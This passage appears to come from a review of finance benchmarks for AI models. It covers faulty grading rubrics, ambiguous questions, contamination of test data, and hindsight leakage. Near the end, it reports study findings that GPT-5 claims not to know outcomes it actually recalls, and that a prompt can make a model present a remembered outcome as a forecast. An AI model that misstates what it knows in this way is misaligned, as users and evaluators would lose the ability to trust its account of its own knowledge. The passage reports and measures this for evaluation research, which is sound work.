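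- A rubric on cash machines requires market shares of 27% for NCR Atleos and 32% for Diebold Nixdorf, in a market worth $25.29 billion. That would give the two companies about $15 billion of revenue from cash machines. The same rubric puts their actual revenues at $2.6 billion each.
- A question dated 9 October 2025 asks about the debts of Simon Property Group, a shopping centre owner, at the latest reported quarter. All 64 points use figures for the quarter that ended on 31 March.
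- A question about Norwegian Cruise Line has 199 points, and 191 of them reproduce one analyst's debt model cell by cell, including its assumptions.

The first three are plain errors, if the article describes them accurately. (The author calls the Simon figures two quarters out of date. On 9 October the company had probably not yet reported its September quarter, so the figures were more likely one quarter behind.) In the Norwegian Cruise Line example, the model may be reasonable, and the fault lies in requiring everyone to use it. The author counts both kinds of problem in the 163.

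FrontierFinance's 74% looks much worse than FinRetrieval's 2.2%, but it counts whole rubrics, and one bad point makes a rubric faulty. If each point had a 2.5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 74% of rubrics with 52 points would contain at least one error. The two benchmarks could therefore have similar error rates per fact. However, the faults in FrontierFinance seem to be concentrated. Several of the published examples affect nearly every point in a rubric, which distorts a score far more than a single error does. The number of rubrics that would fail a correct answer is therefore a more useful figure than the number with any error.

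### The blind re-check

A competitor has a reason to find fault, so the author asked AI models to repeat part of the work. But models can be too quick to report errors. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) gave models sets of company accounts, some clean and some with one altered figure, along with a checklist of relationships to test. In nine of fourteen complete runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the clean accounts, and a model that does this would confirm almost any claimed error.

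For this reason, the author mixed 73 rubrics believed to be faulty with 20 believed to be sound, and removed the labels. The 73 were probably most of the 75 serious cases, though the author doesn't say so. For each rubric, one AI agent argued that it was defective, another defended it, and a third checked the quotations and decided whether a correct answer would fail. The author ran the procedure once with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and once with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

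GPT found a problem in 67 of the 73 suspected rubrics (92%), and Claude found one in all 73. Both also found problems in 5 of the 20 supposedly sound rubrics (25%), which may be false alarms or faults that the author had missed. Either way, the difference between 92% and 25% is good evidence that the author did not select the suspected rubrics arbitrarily.

They agreed much less on how serious the problems were. A third model then gave its own verdict on 72 of the 73.

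| Who judged | Rubrics that would fail a correct answer | Share of all 220 |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 75 | 34% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 54 | 25% |
| Third model | 39 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 13% |
| GPT and Claude both | 26 | 12% |

The models' shares in the last column assume that no rubric outside the 73 would fail a correct answer. GPT and Claude gave the same verdict on 42 of the 73. Given each model's rate of yes verdicts, they would have agreed on about 33 by chance, so their kappa is only 0.23.

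The author then repeated 20 cases unchanged. Claude reached the same decision in 19 of them and GPT in only 11. The author concludes that the models were not deciding at random but draw the line in different places. This is convincing for Claude. For GPT, 11 out of 20 is about what chance would produce on a yes-or-no decision, so its count of 54 deserves little weight. A reasonable estimate is that at least one rubric in eight, and quite possibly more, would fail a correct answer. The re-check left out about 90 of the rubrics the author considers faulty, so the only evidence against those is the author's own judgement.

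As further evidence, the author points out that all eleven systems on Samaya's leaderboard scored lower in the categories where more rubrics have faults. But there are only six categories, and the open-ended ones are harder both to answer and to write a rubric for. For example, one category asks for companies that meet a set of conditions. The author says all 17 of its rubrics have faults, but its scores would probably be low even if they had none.

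### What the faults mean for Samaya's scores

Because a rubric gives partial credit, the limit of 1 − e doesn't apply directly. If a correct answer lost half its points on every seriously faulty rubric, a perfect system would score about 94% on Claude's count and 83% on the author's, before subtracting for the milder faults. Samaya's own system has the highest score in its paper, 56.0%. Wrong rubrics are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for low scores, but they could affect the differences between systems.

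The size of those differences is unclear. The author criticises Samaya for claiming first place based on a 1.6-point lead from a single run. *FrontierFinance* reports a 6.8-point lead over the best competing model, Claude Fable 5. The two figures probably refer to different versions of the leaderboard.

Samaya acknowledges that two analysts can give different but equally valid answers to some questions, and that the one closer to the rubric will score higher. It argues that this evens out over many questions. Averaging removes random error, but not a consistent preference for one group's way of working. The company's experts wrote more than 4,500 questions with rubrics, and Samaya keeps about 4,300 of them for internal development and future releases. The paper doesn't say that the company tuned its system on these. If the company did, the system would have learned what the same experts expect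 in an answer, a chance competitors would not have had.

The question dates may cause errors even where a rubric is correct. According to the paper, each system is given the question's date and told to research the question as of that date. But theagenticanalyst reports that the public code instead tells models to answer as if it were 1 March 2026. If so, a model asked for the latest reported quarter in the Simon Property question would look for results from the end of 2025. It would still fail if the rubric were corrected to give the right figures for June 2025.

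The author has published a verdict on every rubric, with the supporting evidence, and invites Samaya and others to challenge the verdicts. Samaya's web page for *FrontierFinance* lists no corrections.

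## Questions with more than one defensible answer

Analysts calculate many financial measures in more than one accepted way. If a question doesn't say which one to use, a solver's answer can differ from the one in the answer key even though both are correct.

### Three returns on equity from one table

The accounts of Clever Company, the manufacturer in one version of FAMMA's current-assets question, are a simple example. The company earned $14,522 in 2015. Its shareholders' equity (what it owns minus what it owes) was $113,758 at the start of the year and $118,435 at the end. FAMMA's published questions on this table don't include return on equity, but a finance student could easily face one:

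Return on equity = net earnings / shareholders' equity

| Equity used | Amount | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | $118,435 | 12.26% |
| Average of opening and closing | $116,097 | 12.51% |
| Opening | $113,758 | 12.77% |

Analysts calculate return on equity using closing, average or opening equity. Using closing equity requires only one balance sheet. Average equity suits a profit that built up over the whole year, while opening equity gives the return on the money shareholders had in the company when the year began.

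The results for closing and average equity differ by 2%. If the answer key has only one of them, a grader that allows a 1% margin will mark the other wrong.

The size of this gap depends on how much equity changed. If it grew by a share *g* during the year, the return on average equity is larger than the return on closing equity by a factor of

(1 + g) / (1 + g/2)

Clever Company's equity grew by 4.1%, so the two methods' results differ by a factor of 1.02. A 1% margin covers both results only if equity grew by less than about 2%. With the same question wording, the results would differ by a third for a company whose equity doubled.

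In the accounts of New York Patriot, the other company in the question, the columns for the two years are probably swapped. The company kept $2,434 of its 2015 profit, so its retained earnings should have risen by that amount, but in the printed table they fall by exactly $2,434, from $48,598 to $46,164. This is an error rather than an ambiguity, because only one order can be right. Clever Company has more current assets either way, so the published reference answer is unaffected, but a question about New York Patriot's closing equity would have a wrong answer key.

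### Other conventions that change the answer

- *Fiscal or calendar year.* Many companies' financial years don't match the calendar. One analyst may call a year that ends in March 2023 "2022" and another may call it "2023".
- *Reported or adjusted figures.* Workday, a software company, increased its operating income by 126.8% under US accounting rules and by 26% on an adjusted basis. Wang, Kwok and colleagues (2026) use this example in *FinInteract*, a benchmark made of ambiguous questions.
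- *Group or segment.* A company's total and the figure for its main business can both pass for "operating income".
- *Sign.* An item in *FinMMR*, by Tang, E and colleagues, calls for the "percentage decrease" in a company's capital spending, and the reference answer is −110.36. Spending can't fall by more than 100%, so it must have risen by 110.36%. A model that gives this figure as an increase is right, but a program that compares the two numbers would reject it.
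- *Units.* Another FinMMR item concerns the percentage by which Samsung SDS's direct stake in a company is larger than the indirect stake of two other Samsung firms. The stakes are 47.24% and about 9.01%. The key gives the difference, 38.23, which is in percentage points. Read literally, the question has a different answer, because the direct stake is about 425% larger.
- *Rounding.* Rounding after each step can give a slightly different result from rounding once at the end.
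- *Day count.* Some calculations treat a year as 365 days and others as 360.

### The market specialist

Stating a convention gives the return-on-equity question a single answer. Questions of judgement are harder to settle, such as FAMMA's question about whether a market specialist facing many buyers and few sellers should increase or decrease his inventory of shares.

The reference answer is to add shares. The answer from OpenAI's o1 was to reduce the holding by selling into the demand, and Xue and colleagues print it as an example of missing financial knowledge.

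The argument for adding shares is that the waiting orders contain information about where the price may move. With so few sell orders, even a moderate purchase could use them up and push the price higher. The many buy orders also make a sharp fall less likely. A specialist who buys now can probably sell for more later.

The argument for reducing holdings is that a dealer earns money by buying at one price and selling at a slightly higher one, and he risks a loss on every share he keeps in the meantime. A period of strong demand is a good time to sell. Under exchange rules, specialists were also expected to sell from their own holdings when the public wanted to buy and nobody else was selling.

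There is some evidence that dealers behave as o1 suggested. Stoll, in *Dealer Inventory Behavior*, found that dealers in Nasdaq shares tended to sell when prices rose and buy when they fell. Their inventories also tended to shrink on the days before a price increase. However, what these dealers did may not have been the most profitable choice, and they did not have the same duties as a specialist.

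Capponi, Figueroa-López and Yu (2021) include both considerations in a mathematical model of a dealer. The dealer's best orders depend on forecasts of the price and on the cost of selling any remaining shares at the end of the day. Broadly, the dealer has reason to hold more shares if the price is expected to rise, and fewer if the selling cost is high. The FAMMA question includes a hint about the price but no information about the cost.

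Adding shares is the better answer if the question is about profiting from the next price move, while reducing them is better if it is about how dealers usually respond to demand. The word "should" allows both readings. Xue and colleagues state that each open question has "a single correct answer", but for this one the writer would first have to specify the specialist's aim. For example, the writer could ask whether a specialist who has no other obligations and wants to profit from the next price move would prefer to hold more shares or fewer. Some of FrontierFinance's disputed rubrics have a similar weakness, because they require one analyst's assumptions.

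### FinInteract: ambiguity on purpose

FinInteract tests whether a model notices that a question is ambiguous and finds out what the user wants. Each of its 173 items has two answers, as in this one about Meta, the owner of Facebook:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | What was Meta Platforms' operating income? |
| Hidden clarification | The whole company, under US accounting rules, for the year ended 31 December 2023 |
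| Intended answer | $46.75 billion |
| Default answer | $62.87 billion, for the Family of Apps segment |

The default answer is supposed to be what a non-expert would assume, and the intended answer is the one that fits the clarification. The model can search for a passage from the company's filing, which contains both figures. It can also send yes-or-no questions to GPT-5, which plays a simulated user and has the clarification.

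In the Meta example, the labels seem reversed. Most people who ask for a company's operating income want the figure for the whole company, which is labeled the "intended" answer. A model that defaulted to that figure without detecting the ambiguity would get full marks.

GPT-5 also wrote the items, of which 120 are in Chinese and 53 in English. Two finance professionals then reviewed a sample of 60, using a form with eight questions:

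1. Is the question ambiguous on its own?
2. Would a non-expert plausibly choose the default reading?
3. Does the clarification leave only the intended reading?
4. Does it avoid giving away the answer?
5. Is the intended answer correct?
6. Is the default answer correct under its own reading?
7. Does the item have the right label for its type of ambiguity?
8. What yes-or-no question would an analyst ask?

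To pass, an item needed a yes to the first six questions, after the lead author had settled any disagreements. The reviewers rejected only one of the 60 items, which asked about revenue and had a default answer that covered only part of the company's revenue. Wang and colleagues later audited the nine items about how companies recognise revenue and found that most had a similar fault. The sample covered the different types of ambiguity, so the reviewers had probably approved some of these faulty items. They may have been too lenient on the second question.

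In another of the team's checks, five annotators saw only the question and the passage, and wrote down the answer they would put in a key. They were unanimous on 93% of the items and reported noticing a second defensible answer less than 8% of the time. High agreement between annotators is therefore poor evidence that a question is unambiguous.

The two reviewers, whose form explicitly mentioned ambiguity, called the questions ambiguous more than 85% of the time. They had also seen the clarification and both answers, which made the ambiguity much easier to spot. Even so, developers of other benchmarks could ask their reviewers to look for a second answer with little extra work.

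The five annotators chose the default reading 66% of the time and the intended reading 34%, so the default label seems wrong for about a third of the items, perhaps including the Meta one.

### What the models did

The table gives the share of answers that matched the intended reading. For the last column, the model received the clarification and the relevant extracts from the filing.

| Model | Items | Search only | Search and questions | Clarification supplied |
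|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 173 | 6.4% | 20.2% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 173 | 12.1% | 4.6% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 173 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 173 | 28.3% | 11.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 173 | 35.8% | 28.9% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 | 50 | 36% | 30% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 | 6% | 30% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 46% | 44% | not tested |
| Humans | 50 | not tested | 30% | not tested |

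The last column shows that the models could find the right figure once they knew what the user meant. Being able to ask questions helped only five of the sixteen models in the full study.

The models usually asked about the right kind of ambiguity but often failed to use the reply. In 87% of GPT-4o's errors, it did not commit to an answer even after the user had responded, for example by asking again for the exact period. GPT-5-mini kept asking open-ended questions, although the rules allowed only yes-or-no ones. Even when the simulated user could answer open-ended questions, GPT-5-mini still got nothing right.

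The design of the questions may also have contributed. FinInteract's rules forbid dates in the question, so the Meta question doesn't give a year. A careful analyst would ask for the year first, and establishing it through yes-or-no questions can take several turns. Wang and colleagues nonetheless criticise models for focusing on the period instead of the intended ambiguity.

The human score of 30% is surprisingly low. Each person had one yes-or-no question and a passage containing both candidate figures, so picking one at random would have scored about 50%. The figures had no labels, which may have made it hard to tell which one fitted the user's reply. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well an analyst could do in an ordinary conversation.

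The team also graded the same responses against the default answers, to imitate a benchmark with one reference answer per question. With search only, GPT-4o's score rose from 12.1% to 37.0%. GPT-5's rose from 6.4% to 10.4%, and GPT-5-mini's stayed at zero. How much the choice of reading changes a score therefore depends on the model.

### Daloopa's error count

FinInteract's questions are ambiguous by design, so they can't be used to measure how often ambiguity causes errors in ordinary use. Daloopa's *An Open Source Benchmark to Measure LLM Accuracy in Financial Retrieval* attributes about half of the errors on 500 questions to "ambiguous question handling". The answer to each question was a single figure from a company's documents.

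Daloopa sells financial data and was testing its own product. It compared five chatbots with a version of Claude connected to its data service. The connected version gave exactly the right figure 91.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for ChatGPT, the best of the five.

The share of errors that Daloopa put down to ambiguity varied widely. The totals below follow from each system's published accuracy.

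| System | Errors | Attributed to ambiguity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with Daloopa's data | 42 | 12 | 29% |
| ChatGPT | 179 | 62 | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 214 | 85 | 40% |
| Perplexity Finance | 329 | 180 | 55% |
| Claude | 343 | 73 | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 441 | 351 | 80% |
| All six | 1,548 | 763 | 49% |

Gemini alone accounts for nearly half of the errors in this category. Without it, the overall share falls to 37%.

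The category is also broader than its name suggests, because Daloopa counts an error as ambiguous handling if the chatbot's interpretation departs from Daloopa's own labelling instructions. One question, which seems quite specific, was about the full-year 2022 adjusted EBITDA (a measure of operating profit) of YDUQS, a Brazilian education company, in millions of reais. The reference answer is 1,458.7, and Daloopa put Gemini's 1,543.9 and Perplexity's 1,107 in the ambiguous category. Neither chatbot attributed its figure to a different reading of the question, so both figures may simply be wrong.

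However, Daloopa's count may miss some real ambiguity. Another question was about the overseas building orders that Hazama Ando, a Japanese construction company, had yet to complete at the end of fiscal year 2022. The reference answer is ¥10,969 million. ChatGPT and Grok answered ¥14,569 million. Daloopa calls this the fiscal 2023 figure and counts it as a fiscal-year error. Grok cited the results for the year ended 31 March 2023 and labelled that year fiscal 2022. Japanese companies commonly name a financial year after the calendar year in which it begins, so Grok's answer is right by that convention if it quoted the results correctly.

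Daloopa's data service gave the expected figure. A service that labels years the same way as the answer key has an advantage on such questions, even if it is no better at finding documents. This may explain part of its lead on companies whose financial year differs from the calendar year, where it scored 88.2% compared with ChatGPT's 42.4%.

### Fuller wording and stated conventions

The most direct remedy is to state the missing choice in the question. Adding "using average equity" would resolve the ambiguity in the Clever Company example and still leave the solver to find the figures. However, if the writer spells out every step, the question tests only arithmetic.

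Even a carefully worded question can leave out an assumption that changes the answer. *FinMMDocR*, a set of 1,200 questions about long financial documents by Tang, E and colleagues (2026), includes one on how many days a company takes to collect payment from its customers. The question specifies the average of two year-end balances, and the reference answer is 438.2 days. But the solution uses a 365-day year, which the printed question doesn't mention. A 360-day year gives 432.2 days, which is 1.4% lower and would be marked wrong even with a 1% margin.

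Finding these gaps takes reviewers' time. While checking 600 of the items, FinMMDocR's annotators reworded 36 questions, or 6%.

A benchmark could instead give every model the same list of conventions, such as using average balances and naming each financial year after the calendar year it ends in. This is less work than rewriting every question, but the answer key has to follow the list too. FAMMA-Basic's sources may use different conventions, in which case someone would need to recalculate some of the answers. Questions like Vals AI's also test knowledge of unstated conventions, and a list would remove that part of the test.

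### Several accepted answers

For the Clever Company question, an answer key could accept 12.26%, 12.51% and 12.77%. Accepting all three is fair to solvers, but someone has to think of the alternatives in advance, and FinInteract's annotators rarely noticed even one. Each extra answer also gives a model another chance to be right by luck. Requiring the model to state which equity figure it used would reduce this risk, because the grader could check that the number matches the method.

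Accepting alternative answers can raise scores a great deal. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on AmbigQA, an existing set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, its answers matched one chosen reading 39% of the time and any recognised reading 84% of the time. They regard the higher figure as inflated, which is reasonable if a user had a particular reading in mind. An exam question has no such user, and the solver can't know which reading the writer preferred, so the higher figure is arguably fairer for exams.

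### Wider or narrower margins

Error margins on numerical answers are meant to allow for rounding. FinMMDocR and FinMMR both accept answers within 0.2% of the answer key, and FinMMDocR also checks units, percentages and decimal places. Tang and colleagues argue that the 1% margins in some earlier benchmarks are too loose for real financial work.

If the answer key for Clever Company is 12.26%, an answer rounded to 12.3% falls outside a 0.2% margin but within a 1% margin. A strict margin therefore works only if the question includes rounding instructions, as many questions in these two benchmarks do.

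A wider margin is a poor way to allow for different conventions because it can also let errors through. Accepting the answer calculated with average equity as well would require a margin of just over 2%. But a model that misread the company's earnings as $14,252 instead of $14,522 would get 12.03%, which is also within that margin.

Daloopa's results show how much the margin matters. ChatGPT scored 64.2% for exact matches, 76.2% with a 1% margin and 89.5% with a 20% margin. The figures with a margin seem to leave out questions that a chatbot declined to answer, but this makes only a small difference for ChatGPT. Few analysts would accept a figure that was 20% off, but some of the gain comes from accepting harmless rounding. Grok, for example, failed the exact match because it gave YDUQS's profit as 1,459 instead of 1,458.7.

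### Letting the model ask

At work, an analyst who is unsure what a manager wants can ask. If a benchmark lets the model do the same, the question doesn't have to state every assumption, but the benchmark then requires a simulated user, and each item takes several exchanges.

Asking more questions does not necessarily help. When Wang and colleagues required four questions before every answer, GPT-5's score fell from 20.2% to 1.5%. They also tested a more selective approach on 50 items, in which GPT-5 worked through a checklist of possible ambiguities, asked about the unresolved ones and answered only when it had settled them. Its score rose from 34% to 46%, but that is only six more correct answers, and the trial doesn't show which part of the procedure helped.

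FinInteract also can't measure whether a model asks for clarification too often. All of its questions are ambiguous, so a model that always asks is not penalized, although users with clear questions would find this tiresome. To test for it, the benchmark would need similar questions that are already clear, as well as ambiguous ones where every reading gives the same answer. Wang and colleagues call adding these questions the most important extension.

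## Contamination and the ways benchmarks try to prevent it

A question is a poor test of a model that has already seen it, even if the question is clearly worded and its reference answer is correct. Finance questions are especially prone to contamination because many of them come from published teaching material. A model with web access can also find the answer during the test.

### How questions and answers leak

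Contamination often starts before a benchmark exists. The textbooks, quizzes and solution manuals behind FAMMA-Basic and XFinBench were online before they became test items, so training data drawn from a large part of the web may include the original problems together with their solutions.

Rewriting a question only partly protects against contamination. Developers commonly check their training data for test questions by searching for runs of identical words. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases and translations as contamination too, and this kind of search can miss both. If an annotator renamed Wildcat Fund but kept its figures, a model that had memorised the original question could still give the answer, 0.44, from memory.

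FAMMA's makers later released the answers themselves. In 2024 they seem to have kept the test answers private, because their first leaderboard page, *Dataset Statistics* (2024), asked researchers to get in touch by email for test results, which usually took up to ten days. In January 2025, Xue and colleagues published all of FAMMA-Basic with answers and explanations. Two further releases that spring made the material easier to train on:

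- *The text-only version.* It puts the question, the figures and the answer together in plain text, so a text-only training set no longer leaves out the figures.
- *Worked solutions.* The team released 1,273 step-by-step solutions to FAMMA-Basic questions, generated by the DeepSeek-R1 model, as training data for other models.

Xue and colleagues trained several Qwen models on these solutions for five passes through the whole set. LivePro is a reasonable test for the resulting models because its questions are different from the ones they trained on, but their scores on FAMMA-Basic would mean very little.

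*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets. FinMMR is partly a derived dataset, since Tang and colleagues made some of its questions by transforming existing finance benchmarks. Even a developer who excludes a benchmark from training may therefore train on a reworked copy of it under another name.

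Web search is a more direct route to contamination, because a model that can browse could find FAMMA-Basic's answers on Hugging Face. Finding the answers would help a model much more than looking up the theory. In a 2024 experiment, Xue and colleagues let GPT-4o search five volumes of CFA Level III study notes, whose quizzes are not in FAMMA. The notes helped it correct only 20 of 100 questions it had previously got wrong, whereas with the answer key it could have corrected nearly all of them.

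Knowing that a model has seen a benchmark doesn't show how much its score rose as a result. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimates contamination for SARA, a set of questions on US tax law. It puts the level at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 94.85% of the questions correctly, and about 30% for GPT-4.1, which answered 85.66% correctly. But Gemini 3 Pro is also newer and generally stronger, so it would probably have scored higher even if neither model had seen the questions.

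### The fall from FAMMA-Basic to FAMMA-LivePro

Experts wrote LivePro's questions from scratch and its answers are private, so it is tempting to read a lower score on LivePro as the effect of contamination on FAMMA-Basic. Xue and colleagues report that o1's score fell from 88% on Basic to 60% on LivePro, and DeepSeek-R1's from 80% to 55%. (Their results table gives even lower LivePro scores, 51.4% and 46.6%, which correspond to 53 and 48 correct answers out of 103.)

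o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are very unlikely to have learned from FAMMA-Basic's published answer key. The leaderboard lists the o1 version as 17 December 2024, two weeks before the answers were released. The DeepSeek-R1 version is from 20 January 2025, less than three weeks after the release. If either model had seen the questions before, it was probably in the original textbooks and course materials.

The two sets also differ in format. About 54% of the questions in FAMMA-Basic are multiple-choice, compared with 15% in LivePro, and multiple-choice questions are usually easier. Suppose a model answers a share *x* of multiple-choice questions and a share *y* of open questions correctly, and that these shares are the same in both sets. Its scores would then be

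Basic = 0.54*x* + 0.46*y*

LivePro = 0.15*x* + 0.85*y*

The scores differ most when *x* is 100%. A Basic score of 88% for o1 would then mean that it answered about 74% of the open questions correctly, and the LivePro score would be 78%.

| Model | Score on Basic | Lowest LivePro score that format alone could explain | Reported score on LivePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 63% | 55% |

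Format could therefore account for at most 10 of o1's 28 points and 17 of DeepSeek-R1's 25. The actual effect is probably smaller, because neither model is likely to have answered every multiple-choice question correctly.

Chance also affects scores because LivePro has so few distinct questions. If a model tends to get all three language versions of a question right or all three wrong, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 43% to 77%. For DeepSeek-R1, format and bad luck together could explain the whole fall, although this is an extreme case.

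The subjects also differ. LivePro has no questions on financial statement analysis, one of the subfields in which GPT-4o did best in 2024. About a third of the questions in each set are labelled easy, but an easy question from an options trader may be harder than one from a textbook. The practitioners may also have written in a less familiar style than textbook authors. Contamination could have caused much of the fall or none of it, and these scores are not enough to tell which.

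### What a matched comparison would need

To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would need pairs of questions that differ only in whether a model could have seen them. For each of several hundred FAMMA-Basic questions, a writer could write a private version with new figures and wording but the same concept and format. Finance graduates would solve both versions to confirm that they are equally hard.

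Even then, models might do slightly better on the originals because of some difference that the graduates didn't notice. The team should therefore also test a model that predates the release of the answers. With made-up scores, the comparison might look like this:

| Model | Original questions | Private twins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, from before the release | 70% | 69% | 1 point |
| Newer, from after the release | 90% | 82% | 8 points |

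The newer model scores higher on both versions, which reflects ability. Its gap between the two versions is 7 points wider than the older model's, which is the best estimate of how much the release raised its score. The estimate leaves out earlier contamination from the textbooks, because both models could have trained on them.

Spörer uses part of this method for Financial Touchstone, comparing models whose training data ends at different dates. Without twins, though, this comparison can't easily separate contamination from the general improvement of newer models.

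Vals AI already has nearly matched sets of questions. The second version of its Finance Agent benchmark has 27 public questions, 450 available for licence, and 450 that the company keeps for testing. Vals AI chose the three groups to have a similar mix of categories and difficulty. A model trained on the licensed questions should score higher on them than on the test questions. With 450 questions in each group, a gap of more than about 6 points would be hard to attribute to chance. The public questions are too few for this comparison, because the gap would have to be nearly 20 points. Vals AI's results page gives scores only for the test questions.

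### Held-out answers and private questions

FAMMA publishes the LivePro questions without their reference answers, which stops a model from memorising the key. But anyone can work out the answers. A developer could have a finance expert solve the 34 distinct questions in a few days and train a model on the solutions. Solutions could also end up in training data by accident if people discuss the questions online. A solution in one language also answers the same question in the other two.

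Keeping the questions private as well is safer, but testing a commercial model normally requires sending them to the company that runs it. Vals AI's leaderboard for Finance Agent has 81 models, so many companies have received the test questions. These companies generally promise not to train on business customers' requests, but a benchmark's makers can't verify this.

Developers that pay for the licensed questions gain an advantage without any leak, because they can practise on 450 questions with the same mix of topics as the test. If a developer's score then rises, the improvement may come partly from real skill at analysts' work and partly from familiarity with how Vals AI words its questions and what it expects in an answer. A fair leaderboard would therefore show which developers have a licence.

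Keeping questions private also doesn't hide the public company data behind them. Spörer kept Financial Touchstone's questions, answers, and copies of the annual reports off the public web until publication. But the companies publish those reports themselves, so a model may have memorized some of the figures. This matters little if the task is to interpret a passage, but it can spoil a test of whether the model can find a number in a long document.

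### Renewal

If old questions leak, benchmark makers can keep writing new ones. On FAMMA's website, Xue and colleagues promise regular new questions and a full refresh every six months, but they do not appear to have kept this promise. The first refresh was due around August 2025, six months after the LivePro release. In November 2025, FAMMA's data page on Hugging Face showed no changes since 20 May, and the LivePro release is the newest item in the website's news list.

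The effort of writing questions is a likely reason. Unpaid experts wrote LivePro's questions, and they would have had to produce a new set twice a year for the team to check and translate.

Benchmarks can also take new questions from professional exams, which is less work than writing them. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses the 2026 editions of six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. The exam bodies write and publish new questions for each edition, and answer keys are publicly available. An AI coding agent converted the documents into 321 test items, and one author compared every item with the original page. This took about two hours per exam.

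Sugiura and colleagues tested twelve models on six exams, all more recent than the models' reported training cutoffs. Without web access, Claude Fable 5 scored 95.8% and GPT-6 Astra 93.6%. The best models can therefore do very well on finance exams without having seen the questions, so a high score on an older exam isn't in itself a sign of contamination. However, the new exams probably resemble earlier ones, and training on past papers helps models.

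Even with annual renewal, the questions are new only to models trained before the exam. One edition may also be harder than the next, so a developer can't compare this year's score with last year's unless someone also runs the older models on the new edition. Sugiura and colleagues found that models improved when they could search the web for facts they lacked, but the published answer keys are also online. A test that allows web access should block those pages or check which pages each model opened.

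### Fresh numbers from formulas

A program can produce new questions much faster than an exam body. For the Wildcat Fund item, it could keep the wording and the formula but use a return of 14%, a risk-free rate of 3% and a standard deviation of 20%. The answer would then be (14 − 3)/20 = 0.55, which a model could get by applying the formula but not by recalling the original answer of 0.44.

*FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this principle. It has 290 templates, five for each of 58 topics, and each comes with code that fills in the numbers and calculates every step of the solution. The easiest templates take about two steps and the hardest about four. Financial experts reviewed the templates, and the reference answer for a new set of numbers should be right as long as the template is.

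The paper describes the generated data as "contamination-free", which is true of the numbers but not of the templates, because the code is public. A developer could generate thousands of practice questions from each template and train a model on them. The model would have learned 290 procedures, and a high score would be weak evidence that it could choose a method for an unfamiliar problem. Keeping some templates private would help. GPT-4.1 had the highest accuracy in the paper, at about 85% of final answers correct, which is a useful baseline for judging later models that may have trained on the templates.

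FinMathBench, a Chinese-language benchmark, varies more than the numbers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FinMathBench*, started with 148 financial formulas and generated questions in four steps:

1. A program chooses random values for a formula's inputs, within realistic limits, and calculates the result.
2. It hides one of the values, which becomes the reference answer. For the Sharpe ratio, it could give the ratio, the return and the risk-free rate, and ask for the standard deviation.
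3. DeepSeek-R1 writes a question around the remaining values, with some irrelevant financial terms as a distraction.
4. The program checks that all the values appear in the question exactly as given.

This produced 424 questions. An expert then checked each one and found that 22 (5.2%) were faulty, for example because the unknown was unclear or the question needed another formula. The experts corrected these before the team released the benchmark.

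Another program joined two, three or four of the corrected questions into a chain, in which the answer to one becomes an input to the next. This added 522 questions, for a total of 946. The program matches values by unit, so an amount in yuan from an insurance formula can become the purchase price in a question about futures. The arithmetic is valid, but such a chain may have little financial meaning.

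The published set of 946 questions can leak like any other. Protection comes from running the generator again, but the new questions would also need checking. Without it, about 5% of the single-formula questions would be faulty. A chain of four would be sound only if all four of its parts were, and

1 − 0.948⁴ = 19%

of these chains would contain at least one faulty part. Generating questions therefore removes most of the writing but not the expert review.

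Generated questions could also be easier for the model that wrote them. When models could write code to solve the single-formula questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 40 tested, at 92.5%. The next model scored 90.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. A second set of questions written by another model would show whether the advantage is real.

### Hindsight

Some questions ask what an analyst could have known on a particular date. A model that answers a question dated 2024 with information from 2025 has an unfair advantage, known as *hindsight leakage* or *look-ahead bias*. The information can come from a web search or from the model's training data.

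One question in Samaya AI's FrontierFinance, dated 9 September 2024, is about how financial markets would respond to four possible outcomes of the coming US election. The public code has models answer as if it were 1 March 2026 and gives them live web access, according to theagenticanalyst. A model could look up who won and how share prices moved afterwards. Another question, from June 2025, is about which market interventions the Chinese government was considering, and a model could also find out which ones it later carried out.

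The paper does not measure how much this affects scores. Knowing what happened probably helps a model most when the rubric rewards points that later events made prominent. For the election question, knowing the winner reveals nothing certain about the other three outcomes, and a model that describes only what happened could miss points.

Limiting searches to pages from before the question date would stop a model from looking up what happened, but it may still have learned the outcome in training. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by testing models without web access on FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, share prices and interest-rate decisions. One of them is the inflation rate in June 2023, with the options 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%.

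A model could often answer such a question by repeating the previous month's value, without remembering the month being asked about. This works for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left those out when measuring knowledge. For interest-rate decisions, where "unchanged" is correct 78% of the time, they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. A model that guesses at random would get about 27% right under these rules.

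The study tested three common safeguards against hindsight:

| Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Use only events after the developer's stated training cutoff | Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although its stated cutoff is December 2023 |
| Ask the model whether it knows the outcome | GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but claimed to know only 38% |
| Tell the model to answer as of an earlier date | GPT-5's claims to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed |

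The second result is the most troubling for anyone who relies on a model's own account of what it knows. GPT-5 correctly answered 75% of the questions about facts it said it did not know from the period it knew about. For later facts, the figure was 33%, only slightly above chance, so most of the correct answers about the earlier period probably came from memory rather than guessing. The third result means that a prompt can make a model present a remembered outcome as a forecast.

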